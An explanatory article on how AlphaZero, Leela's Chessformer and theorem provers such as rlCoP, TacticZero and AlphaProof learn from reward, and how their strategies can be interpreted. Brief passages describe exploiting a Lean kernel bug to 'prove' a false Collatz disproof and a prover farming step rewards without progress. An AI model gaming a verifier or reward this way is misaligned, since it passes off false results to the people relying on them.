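# Learning chess and theorem proving from reward: what the learned strategies show and what they hide

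## Chess, formal proof and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The company DeepMind used this method to build AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs for hard mathematics competition problems in a language that a computer can check.

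In both chess and formal proof, the reward defines success but doesn't specify how to achieve it. The program's method is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no person chose, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it learned. How much they can discover depends a good deal on how the program learns.

### States, actions, reward and return

Four terms describe any reinforcement learning problem. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is something the program can do there. A reward is a single number that follows an action. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present moment until the attempt (researchers call it an episode) ends. If the rewards still to come are r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, then

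G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and the program learns to make G large, even where that means passing up a reward now for a bigger one later.

In chess, the state is the position on the board plus facts that the rules need but the board does not show, such as whether a player may still castle. The actions are the legal moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scored each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Moves before the end receive no reward, so the return from every position is the final result. A loss after sixty moves gives a single −1, which does not show which move was the mistake. It takes many games to see that some moves are followed by a loss more often than their alternatives.

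Designers could speed this up by rewarding the program for capturing pieces, but it might then learn to grab pieces and lose the game. Rewarding only the result avoids that risk. It also means the reward contains nothing about material, king safety or any other idea from chess books, so if such ideas turn up inside the program, they were not written into the reward.

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, uses examples labeled with the right answer. A reinforcement learner gets only a score, so it has to try actions without knowing how good they are. It plays badly if it experiments all the time, but if it never experiments, it stays with the first passable move it found.

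### Policy, value and the network that computes them

A policy assigns a probability, written π(a|s), to each possible action a in a given state s. A value is the average return the program can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. On the chess scale above, a value of 0.5 could mean either that half the games from a position end in wins and half in draws, or that three quarters end in wins and a quarter in losses.

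Chess has far too many positions for a table of policies and values, so AlphaZero computes both with a neural network:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, p the list of move probabilities, v the value, and θ all the adjustable numbers in the network. Silver and colleagues encoded a move as one of 64 starting squares combined with one of 73 ways of moving, giving 4,672 possibilities. They set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the probabilities of the legal moves.

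A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. In a simple layer each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, followed by a small non-linear step such as replacing negative results with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the offset b belong to θ. Training adjusts them in tiny steps, each in the direction that brings the network's outputs closer to their targets, and once training stops they are the same for every position. The results a, called activations, differ from one input to the next. Researchers look at them to learn what a network computes about a particular position.

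AlphaZero's activations come without labels. One activation might track how exposed a king is, or a mixture of several things that have no name. Older chess programs were easier to interpret. In the 2016 version of Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the evaluation was a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, so a programmer could look up which feature had lowered a score.

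AlphaZero and AlphaProof both add a tree search to the network, which tries out sequences of moves or proof steps before the program makes a choice. The policy guides which branches to try, and the value estimates how promising the state at the end of a branch is.

### Lean and a very small proof

To treat mathematics in the same way, we first have to turn proving into a series of actions with a recognisable end. Proof assistants do this. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. The best known is Lean, which dates from 2013 and which mathematicians have adopted more widely than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In *Lean*, its creator, de Moura (2026), presents theorem proving as a game, and slides from Lean (2026) compare tactics, the commands that advance a proof,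 to the moves of that game.

Take the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P". Lean writes ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". This proof follows one in Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  cases h with
  | intro hp hq =>
    constructor
    exact hq
    exact hp
```

The word `by` opens a list of tactics. The first, `intro h`, assumes the left-hand side and gives the assumption the name h. Lean then displays this proof state:

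```
P Q : Prop
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The top line records that P and Q are propositions. Below it stands the available assumption, and after the sign ⊢ comes the goal, the thing still to prove. The next tactic, `cases h`, takes the assumption apart:

```
P Q : Prop
hp : P
hq : Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The goal has not changed, but P and Q are now separate assumptions. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P. Then `exact hq` closes the first with the assumption that Q holds, `exact hp` closes the second, and no goals remain.

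This already has the structure of a reinforcement learning episode. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the AlphaProof paper, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat the proof state as the state and the text of a tactic as the action. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a tactic splits the goal, they use the lowest return among the parts, which belongs to the longest branch, rather than the sum. The proof above uses five tactics but has a return of −4, because the two `exact` steps are on different branches. This rule encourages splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty.

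The same paper gives a shorter proof of this theorem. The proof introduces the assumption and then finishes with `simp`, an automatic simplifier. It uses two tactics, so its return is −2. This is higher than the long proof's return, although a beginner would probably learn more from the long one.

Tactics are only instructions, however. What they build is a proof term, and for this theorem it can be as short as

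```
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

which is a function that takes a proof of P paired with a proof of Q and returns the pair in the other order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the term really has the type that the theorem states. Since every tactic has to produce a term that passes this check, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's language reference points out. A neural network can propose the tactics and nobody needs to trust the network. *What is the kernel?* gives the reason for keeping this part small: people then have little code to trust, and outsiders can write their own version and check the same proofs again.

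If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file uses. The kernel cannot check whether that statement is the one its author intended, and Lean's developers distinguish these two questions in their guide to validating proofs. If someone types P ∧ Q → P by mistake, for example, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

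The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for one that allowed a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug surfaced after Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited the bug. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, though Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda together. Such failures are rare, but they matter particularly for learning from reward because the program trains on the kernel's verdict, so a false proof that exploited a bug would earn the same reward as a valid one.

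### Where chess and proof resemble each other, and where they part

Chess and formal proof suit learning from reward mainly because both have exact rules. A program that has the rules of chess can work out the position after any move and recognise checkmate or a draw. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules for these purposes. Lean similarly works out what remains to be proved after each step and checks whether the proof is complete. No person has to grade the attempts, so the program can make millions of them.

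Mathematics written in ordinary English has no check this reliable. Hubert and colleagues write that researchers usually compare a program's final answer with a known solution, or use systems that are not fully reliable to compare its steps with a reference proof. Checking only the final answer can miss errors, because a wrong argument can still lead to a right answer.

A win in chess depends on the opponent, whereas a valid proof is valid regardless of who reads it. A trap that beats a weak chess player, for example, may lose to a strong one.

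Chess also has a single starting position. A program can generate its own practice games by playing both sides from there, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. In mathematics, each theorem is a separate starting point, so someone has to supply many varied statements, and these may be too easy or too hard for the program to learn from.

A proof has no opponent. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game, in which the search can return to any earlier state and continue from there. A chess player cannot take back a move once the opponent has replied. The contrast is only partial, however, because when a proof step splits a goal into subgoals, the prover must prove all of them, much as a chess player must be able to answer every possible reply.

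 A plan in chess has to answer every good reply, a proof has to close every subgoal, and in both the hardest branch decides.

Two smaller differences affect how the programs search. AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of encoded moves, whereas tactics are strings of text, with no complete list to choose from. Every chess game also ends in a result, while a proof attempt can run out of time. After a timeout, it is unclear whether the statement is false or has a proof that the program didn't find.

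### What counts as a learned strategy, and how to test a claim about one

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what to do in every state. By that definition the whole policy is one strategy, which is far too large for anyone to understand. Here, a strategy means a pattern of action that recurs across many states, tends to raise the return, and came from training rather than from programmers. Giving up a pawn to open lines towards the enemy king would count if the program does it in many similar positions. So would a habit of proving a more general statement because it is easier to prove. A single surprising move does not count until someone shows which other moves it belongs with.

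Researchers can look for patterns in a system's moves or proofs, which are easy to read, but different computations can lead to the same move. A system may sacrifice a rook because it found a forced mate, or because it generally evaluates positions with an exposed enemy king as winning. A finished proof gives the complete argument but omits the failed attempts that came before it.

The search record preserves more of that history. It shows which continuations the program tried and how often it returned to each, so it may reveal whether the program ever considered the mating line. The record also includes the network's estimate for a position, such as 0.8, but not the reason for that estimate. If there is a compact reason, it lies in the network's activations.

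"Understanding" a strategy can mean several things, and four tests help to keep them apart.

The prediction test measures whether a person who has a description of the strategy can predict what the program will do in new states. Easy cases are weak evidence, since almost any player will recapture a queen. Positions are informative when the description and ordinary good play lead to different moves. The description also has to be simpler than the program, because an exact copy of the network would predict everything the program does without explaining it.

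For the naming test, researchers try to identify the concepts that the network uses. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* argues that if a strong network's representations bear no resemblance to human concepts, there will be a limit to how well people can understand faithful explanations of its decisions.

A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced a decision, rather than a cause that only sounds right. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) mainly used probes, which are small models trained to predict a given concept from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information.

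Intervention tests address that gap. Researchers change the supposed cause inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes as their account predicts. For example, they might shift the activations along a direction that seems to represent king safety (a technique called steering) and check whether the policy chooses more defensive moves. They also need to compare the result with random shifts of the same size, because almost any sufficiently large disturbance will alter a network's moves.

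The teaching test measures whether people do better on new positions or theorems after studying the strategy. Success does not establish that an explanation is faithful, because a grandmaster may learn to play a move for a sound human reason that had no part in the network's computation. An accurate explanation could also fail the test if the strategy depends on comparing thousands of positions, because a human player could not use it.

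## How a program learns chess by playing itself

Before each move in a practice game, AlphaZero runs a search that compares hundreds of possible continuations. It then trains its network to predict which move the search will favour. The next search uses the improved network, so it can spend its time on more promising lines. AlphaZero repeats this cycle over tens of millions of games.

Programs had learned games from their own play long before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, using a neural network that estimated who would win. It learned by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate a little towards the estimate one turn later, so that the result gradually affects the estimates for earlier positions. Silver and colleagues describe two chess programs that used a variant of this method. KnightCap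 reached human master level after training against a strong computer opponent, starting from piece values set by its programmers. Giraffe trained by self-play and played about as well as an international master. Both relied on handmade maps of attacked and defended squares, and both used the learned evaluation inside a conventional chess search. Learning improved how they evaluated positions, but people still wrote the rules for which lines to search, whereas AlphaZero learns that as well.

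### From the board to the network's outputs

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, none of which encodes how much each type of piece is worth. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. The grid for the player's own knights, for example, has a 1 on each square they occupy and a 0 everywhere else. Two more grids record whether the position has occurred before. The stack includes these 14 grids for the current position and each of the previous seven, which makes 112. The remaining seven hold the player's colour, the move count, the four castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is used for the fifty-move draw rule.

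A convolutional network processes the stack. Each layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board to compute new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours, so information needs several layers to get from one corner to the other. Silver and colleagues point out that this suits Go, where adjacent points matter most, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. They still used the design for chess. Its final layers produce the policy p and the value v.

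At the start of training the weights are random, so both outputs are useless. The search has to add something that the network lacks.

### The search rule

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses the network's value estimate instead.

The tree starts with the present position, the root. Each round of growth, called a simulation, adds one position. The program follows moves down from the root until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates once. The network's policy gives the starting probabilities for the moves from there. The program then includes the network's value in the average for every move on the path back to the root, flipping the sign at each step because a position worth 0.3 to White is worth −0.3 to Black. If the new position is checkmate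 or a draw, the program uses the result under the rules of chess instead of the network's estimate.

To decide which move to follow, the program gives every legal move a a score and takes the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of all simulations that have gone through the move so far, from the viewpoint of the player who makes it. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gave the move before any search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this position and on to one of its moves, and n(a) is how many of them chose a. The constant c sets how strongly the second term counts. (AlphaZero lets c rise slowly as visits accumulate, but a fixed value is enough to see how the rule works.)

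The second term is a bonus for a move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. It shrinks each time the search visits the move, because n(a) is in the denominator, and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, because √N keeps rising.

Suppose a position has two legal moves and c = 1.5. The network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2. After 24 simulations, A has 14 visits and an average value of 0.10, and B has 10 visits and an average value of 0.40. The square root of 24 is about 4.90, so the scores are

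A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 4.90 / 15 ≈ 0.49

B: 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 4.90 / 11 ≈ 0.53

and the search visits B next. The policy favoured A by four to one, but the positions after B have turned out better.

If this visit returns another 0.40, B's score stays ahead of A's, at about 0.53 to 0.50, and B gets the next visit too. If the search finds a strong reply and the visit returns −0.26, B's average drops to 0.34 and its score to about 0.47, so the search goes back to A.

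Conventional engines such as the Stockfish of 2016 instead use minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best move, so the evaluation at the end of the best line passes unchanged to the root. A shortcut called alpha-beta lets them skip branches that cannot affect the result. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's averaging works better with a neural network because the network occasionally makes large errors. Minimax picks out extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest error to the root, whereas errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over many positions. The drawback of averaging is that a single refutation among many harmless replies barely changes the average until the search has returned to it several times.

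### From visit counts to a move

After the visit to B, the counts in the example are 14 and 11, so the visit shares are 14/25 = 0.56 and 11/25 = 0.44. The search outputs these shares, written π. During practice games, AlphaZero picks its move at random with these probabilities, which gives it varied games to learn from. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

After only 25 visits, the most visited move would still be A, although B has the higher average. Choosing by visits is useful because an average over a few visits may rest on one or two bad estimates, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. If A's average stayed at 0.10 and B's at 0.40 throughout, B would get about 692 of the 800 visits, and A's share would fall to roughly 0.13.

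The search may never try a move with a very low prior. If the prior is 0.0001, the move's bonus is only about 0.004 even after 800 simulations, so the network may never learn that the move was good. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search occasionally visits moves to which the policy gave almost no probability.

### What the network learns from a game

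AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: 1, 0 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Very long games count as draws. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the visit shares π for the policy and the result z for the value. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following loss small:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

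The first term is the squared difference between the game's result and the network's value, v. When v is 0.3, this term is 0.49 if the player went on to win and 1.69 if the player lost. Over many similar positions, the average result is the value that minimizes the total, so v comes to estimate how well the player will do.

The second term compares the network's policy p with the visit shares. The notation πᵀ log p means that one multiplies each move's visit share by the logarithm of the network's probability for it and adds up the products. For the example, with natural logarithms, the term is

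−(0.56 × log 0.8 + 0.44 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.83

and it reaches its minimum, about 0.69, when the policy is exactly 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B. When a similar position comes up again, B starts with a higher prior, and the search can use the visits it saves to look deeper.

In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the search rule. This term keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

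The two targets complement each other because the result is a single score for the whole game, while the visit shares provide a separate correction for each move.

The program's value estimates are random at first, so a search guided by them should give random visit shares. Learning can still begin because the rules provide new information by determining the result of each game. Even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so the estimates can first become accurate for positions close to the end. The search can then recognise, a few moves earlier, which continuations lead to those positions, and useful estimates spread backwards from the end of the game.

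The search is not guaranteed to improve the policy in every position. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, the search will visit moves that lead to it more often, and the new target may be worse than the old policy. Only the results of games correct such an error, and only if AlphaZero reaches the positions that expose it.

### The match with Stockfish

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the full results for a chess network that had trained for about nine hours. Nine hours is a poor measure of the computation involved, because the team used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to generate games, and 16 newer ones to train on them. Training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each. The 2017 preprint lists 44 million games for a run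 of the same length, or about 1,360 per second.

To measure progress, they used Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference d between two players predicts the stronger one's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after about four hours and 300,000 training steps. Other runs from fresh random weights reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice of starting weights.

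AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish that had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading competition for chess programs. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Draws are so common between strong chess programs that they keep the Elo gap small, so the ratio of wins to losses gives a better idea of how one-sided the match was.

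The hardware is harder to compare. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship, and AlphaZero ran on 44 cores and four TPUs. Stockfish could not have used the TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been far slower without them. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves, and it beat Stockfish from each of the popular human openings the team tried.

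In these matches AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, which meant it searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which directs the search towards a few promising lines.

### Learning without the rules

DeepMind's next program, MuZero (2019), learns a substitute for the rules that AlphaZero's search relies on. One part of its network turns the real position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a move, and a third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero, but through hidden states instead of real positions.

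Training compares these predictions with what happened in the games. If MuZero predicts five moves ahead, the policy and value it computes there should match the search result and the outcome from the position five moves later. Training does not require the hidden state to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, though not entirely "without the rules", since it still receives the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game.

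MuZero's play is harder to understand than AlphaZero's. A chess player can read a line in AlphaZero's search tree as a sequence of board positions, whereas each entry in MuZero's tree is a list of numbers that may not correspond to a legal position.

### Leela Chess Zero and the Chessformer

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Most later work with this kind of network uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began in 2018 and rebuilt AlphaZero's method from the published description. In 2019 Leela became the first neural-network engine to win the TCEC Superfinal, a 100-game match between the season's two best programs, beating Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5.

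Leela's developers have since replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the new design. Each of the 64 squares is a token, the unit a transformer works on, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from any other. A bishop's square can therefore take in information from the far end of its diagonal within a single layer, where a convolutional network would need several.

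The network also needs to know how the squares relate to each other. Language models mostly treat tokens as more closely related the nearer they stand in the text, but on a chessboard two opposite corners are one bishop move apart. The Chessformer therefore computes how much square i draws on square j from a sum:

attention score(i, j) = match(i, j) + bias(i, j)

The match term depends on what the two squares currently represent. The bias depends on where the squares are and on the type of position, since the network recomputes it from the whole board each time. In Monroe and colleagues' example of a white rook on c1, the match term picks out important pieces all over the board and the bias picks out squares that a rook could reach. Together they point to a pinned black knight on c5. In another part of the network, the bias covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and changes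 to the king's movement late in the game, when kings become active.

In a test with small networks of about 4 million weights, this bias added 83 Elo points over the simplest way of encoding location. A fixed bias that depended only on the distance and direction between squares added 40.

The larger test compared two networks of nearly equal size in the same Leela engine, a 191-million-weight Chessformer and a 195-million-weight convolutional network. They played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, and the Chessformer led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. The games started from deliberately unbalanced openings, which make draws rarer. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in a similar test after 14 months of work, from version 16 to version 17.

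Monroe and colleagues trained this Chessformer on stored games from an earlier Leela run instead of having it play itself. A smaller transformer had produced those games, searching 600 positions per move. As before, the new network learned to predict the search's visit shares and the game results, and it became stronger than the smaller one. Chessformers trained on games from convolutional networks became about as strong as those trained on games from other Chessformers, so a network trained this way mainly copies the conclusions of the search.

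Leela engines using earlier Chessformer networks won three TCEC events ahead of Stockfish: the eleventh Cup in 2023 and the sixth and seventh Swiss tournaments in 2024. According to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*, Leela won nine of its eleven matches in the seventh Swiss and finished one point ahead of Stockfish 17.

Stockfish has nevertheless kept winning the main competition. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the most recent season, which ended in April 2026, by 59 to 41. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, and Leela did not reach the final. Leela reached the final of the TCEC Cup in November 2026 but lost narrowly, with four wins, five losses and 15 draws.

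Stockfish now also relies on learned evaluation, so these results don't show that handwritten chess knowledge is superior. It added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020 and removed all handcrafted features in 2023, but kept its fast alpha-beta search. Leela evaluates relatively few positions with a large network, while Stockfish evaluates many more with a small one.

### How much of the strength lies in the network

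Monroe and colleagues separated the network from the search by switching the search off, which they did in two ways. In the policy version, the program plays the move the policy rates highest after a single pass through the network. In the value version, it uses the rules to make each legal move in turn, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This takes about 20 passes and amounts to a search one move deep. They also tested the convolutional Leela network and the strongest network from Ruoss and colleagues' (2024) earlier project on chess without search.

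| Network | Choice of move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | policy | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer | value | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Convolutional Leela | policy | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Convolutional Leela | value | 2168 | 92.5% |
| Ruoss and colleagues | value | 2299 | 94.2% |

The ratings come from games among these searchless players, on a scale set by the rating that Ruoss and colleagues reported for their network, so they do not show how far ahead full engines are. Using a single pass through the network, the Chessformer's policy beats the network of Ruoss and colleagues with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. It also solves more than nine in ten puzzles, many of which a person would solve by calculating several moves ahead. According to Monroe and colleagues, searchless networks that learn from a strong engine can reach grandmaster level.

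Full engines' lead over grandmasters seems to come largely from search, partly because search can correct the network's mistakes. Looking even one move ahead using the rules of chess adds 92 points for the Chessformer and 72 for the convolutional network.

The network and the search depend on each other, so their contributions to playing strength do not simply add up. Every value in the search tree comes from the network, and a better network makes the same search stronger, by more than 100 points in the Leela engine. The network's policy, in turn, is largely a compressed record of past searches. There is also evidence that Leela's network itself does some looking ahead within a single pass.

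This limits what researchers can learn by inspecting a network. Its activations may explain which moves get high priors and how favourable the position looks, but they cannot by themselves explain a move that the engine chose because the search overruled those initial estimates.

Silver and colleagues illustrate how AlphaZero's search develops in a position from a game against Stockfish, showing the most visited positions in the tree at stages from 100 to a million simulations. AlphaZero, playing White, considered pushing its c-pawn but eventually pushed its d-pawn. To explain this choice, a researcher would have to follow how the values of the two moves changed as the tree grew, and then ask why the network gave the decisive positions deep in the tree the values it did.

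## How a program learns to prove theorems from its own attempts

A prover that learns from its own attempts needs a way to find its first proofs, because if it picks steps at random, it usually runs out of time and gets almost nothing to learn from. A chess program that moves at random still finishes its games and can learn from every result. The prover also needs a way to tell which steps in a successful attempt mattered.

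### Proving as a series of decisions

At each step of a proof attempt, a prover has to choose an open goal, a tactic and often arguments for the tactic. Most of these arguments are earlier theorems, called premises. The prover also has to choose whether to continue from the current proof state or go back to an earlier one.

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) give a small example of a proof, showing that x + 0 = x for every natural number x. The first step applies a general tactic for using a known theorem, with the principle of induction as its premise. This leaves two goals to prove, that 0 + 0 = 0 and that if x + 0 = x, then (x + 1) + 0 = x + 1. A tactic for simple arithmetic proves each of them.

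The arithmetic steps are easy to find, but the induction step is not. Bansal and colleagues' prover has only a few tactics, but it has about 10,000 possible premises at an average step. Even with a single tactic that takes one premise, there would be about 100 million ways to choose the first two steps.

### Learning which steps to avoid: rlCoP

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) built a prover called rlCoP that uses very small logical steps, called inferences, instead of tactics. It proves a theorem by contradiction, assuming that the theorem is false and looking for a conflict with the axioms.

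Suppose the assumptions are that P(0) holds, that P(x + 1) holds whenever P(x) does, and that P(0) does not hold. The first and third contradict each other, so one step finishes the proof. But a prover that starts from P(0) can also apply the second assumption to get P(1), then P(2), and so on forever. mlCoP, the program Kaliszyk and colleagues used for comparison, avoids this by trying all the shallow proofs before any deeper ones. They removed that ordering from rlCoP and relied on learning to keep it out of endless branches.

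rlCoP searches much as AlphaZero does, with 2,000 simulations before each step that it commits to. Its policy learns from how often the search tried each inference. Its value learns from the outcome. A state on the way to a proof gets the target 0.99^d, where d is the number of inferences still to go, and a state in a failed attempt gets 0. That is a crude label, since the search may simply have missed a proof, but it lets the program learn something from failures.

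The learned parts of rlCoP are sets of decision trees rather than neural networks, and their inputs are features that people designed, such as the number of open goals. Kaliszyk and colleagues' claim that rlCoP uses "practically no domain heuristics" is therefore truer of its search than of its inputs.

The first test of rlCoP used 2,003 problems from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, with a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem. Choosing inferences at random solved 434, tree search without learning solved 770, and mlCoP solved 876. Over 20 rounds of proving and retraining, rlCoP solved at most 1,087 with only a learned policy, 856 with only a learned value, and 1,235 with both. The policy seems to account for most of the improvement, and the value helped more when combined with the policy than alone.

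rlCoP had also practised on these problems. For a stricter test, Kaliszyk and colleagues trained it on 29,272 problems and held back another 3,252. It solved 1,624 of the unseen problems, 42.1% more than mlCoP's 1,143. Both programs were allowed the same number of inferences, not the same time, and rlCoP makes only about a quarter as many inferences per second. But extra time does not help mlCoP much. On the smaller set, twenty times as many inferences raised its total only from 876 to 1,034.

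### Finding the right premises without human proofs

Bansal and colleagues worked with HOL Light, a proof assistant older than Lean. Their network scores the tactics and the available premises for each goal, and a simple breadth-first search tries the best combinations. The network trains only on completed proofs.

Without human proofs to start from, this loop stalled. The network kept choosing premises it already rated highly, proved almost nothing new, and so produced no new training data. It ended up proving 7.0% of 3,225 theorems outside the training set.

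Their remedy was to mix the network's choices with premises that share symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols. A symbol that occurs in n of N theorems has a weight of log(N/n). With 10,000 theorems, a symbol that occurs in ten has a weight of about 6.9, and one that occurs in half has a weight of about 0.7.

Most of these extra premises are irrelevant, but a tactic can still work with some of them. Bansal and colleagues added random premises to human proof steps that used MESON, a tactic that runs its own small proof search. MESON still succeeded 87% of the time with eight extra premises, but only 6% of the time with 32.

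After each successful proof, the program repeats every step with one premise removed. A proof assistant can recheck a step in a fraction of a second. If the result stays the same, the premise was unnecessary, so the program drops it and later trains the network on it as an example of what not to choose. Chess has no equally clean test, because nobody can delete one move from a won game and check whether the rest still wins.

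With these changes the prover reached 56.3% without seeing any human proofs. A network of the same design trained only on human proofs reached 49.95%, and one trained on both human proofs and its own reached 59.9%. The first comparison slightly favours learning without imitation, because the imitating network did not practise. The 3.6-point gap between the two provers that did practise is a better measure of how much the human proofs helped here. A single practice run took over 25 years of processor time, spread over 2,000 processors.

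### Learning when to go back: TacticZero

In both of these systems, people wrote the rule that determines where the search goes next. The program in *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) learns to make that choice as well.

TacticZero keeps several lists of goals, and proving every goal on any one list would prove the theorem. Each successful tactic creates a new list and leaves the old ones in place. For example, if the program has a list of two goals and an unwise case split on one of them produces a list of three, it can return to the two-goal list and try a simplifier instead. A network scores each goal by how easy it looks to prove. The program adds up the scores on each list and turns the totals into probabilities for choosing a list. Other networks then choose one of nine tactics and its arguments.

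The program receives 5 points for a proof, or 15 if the theorem has been hard for it, and loses 5 for a failed attempt. Each step also receives a small reward of 0.1 if it produces new subgoals, 0.2 if it closes a subgoal, and −0.1 otherwise. Training makes choices that led to high returns more likely and those that led to low returns less likely, so the program also learns from failed attempts. The program could collect the small rewards without getting closer to a proof, just as a chess program rewarded for captures could take pieces without getting closer to a win. Wu and colleagues included the penalty for failure partly to discourage this.

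TacticZero proved 132 of 268 unseen theorems in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, with ten seconds for each. Three conventional provers, E, Vampire and Z3, together proved 112, including 51 that TacticZero missed. TacticZero proved 71 that none of them did. However, Wu and colleagues had selected theorems that they knew to be provable with TacticZero's nine tactics, which probably favoured it. In a more informative test of the learned search, they kept the learned tactics but replaced the learned choice of list with a fixed search rule. The best version proved 116 theorems, so learning when to go back added at least 16.

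### Tactics as text

A menu of nine tactics leaves out something that mathematicians do all the time, which is to introduce a new object. To prove that there is always a prime larger than n, for example, one can consider the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. In Lean that step is

```
let p := minFac (n! + 1)
```

and no fixed menu would contain it. A language model can write such a step because it produces tactics as text, one piece at a time.

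HyperTree Proof Search, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, combined a transformer of this kind with a tree search that works on each subgoal separately. It solved 41.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school competition problems. Training the system took the equivalent of 1,260 days on one A100, a processor widely used for neural networks. AlphaProof uses the same basic structure at a much larger scale.

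### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion weights. Its encoder takes in the proof state as the text that Lean displays. A second part generates possible tactics, and a third estimates the return. Before the network learns from its own attempts, it trains on ordinary text, computer code and human proofs.

When the search reaches a new proof state, the network writes several tactics and Lean runs them. The program throws out those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then chooses among the rest with AlphaZero's rule, an average value plus a bonus for promising tactics that it has rarely tried. Because AlphaProof's values count steps, it first converts them to a scale from 0 to 1:

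Q = γ^(d − 1)

where d is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, for illustration, a state that needs one more tactic scores 1 and a state that needs six scores about 0.59.

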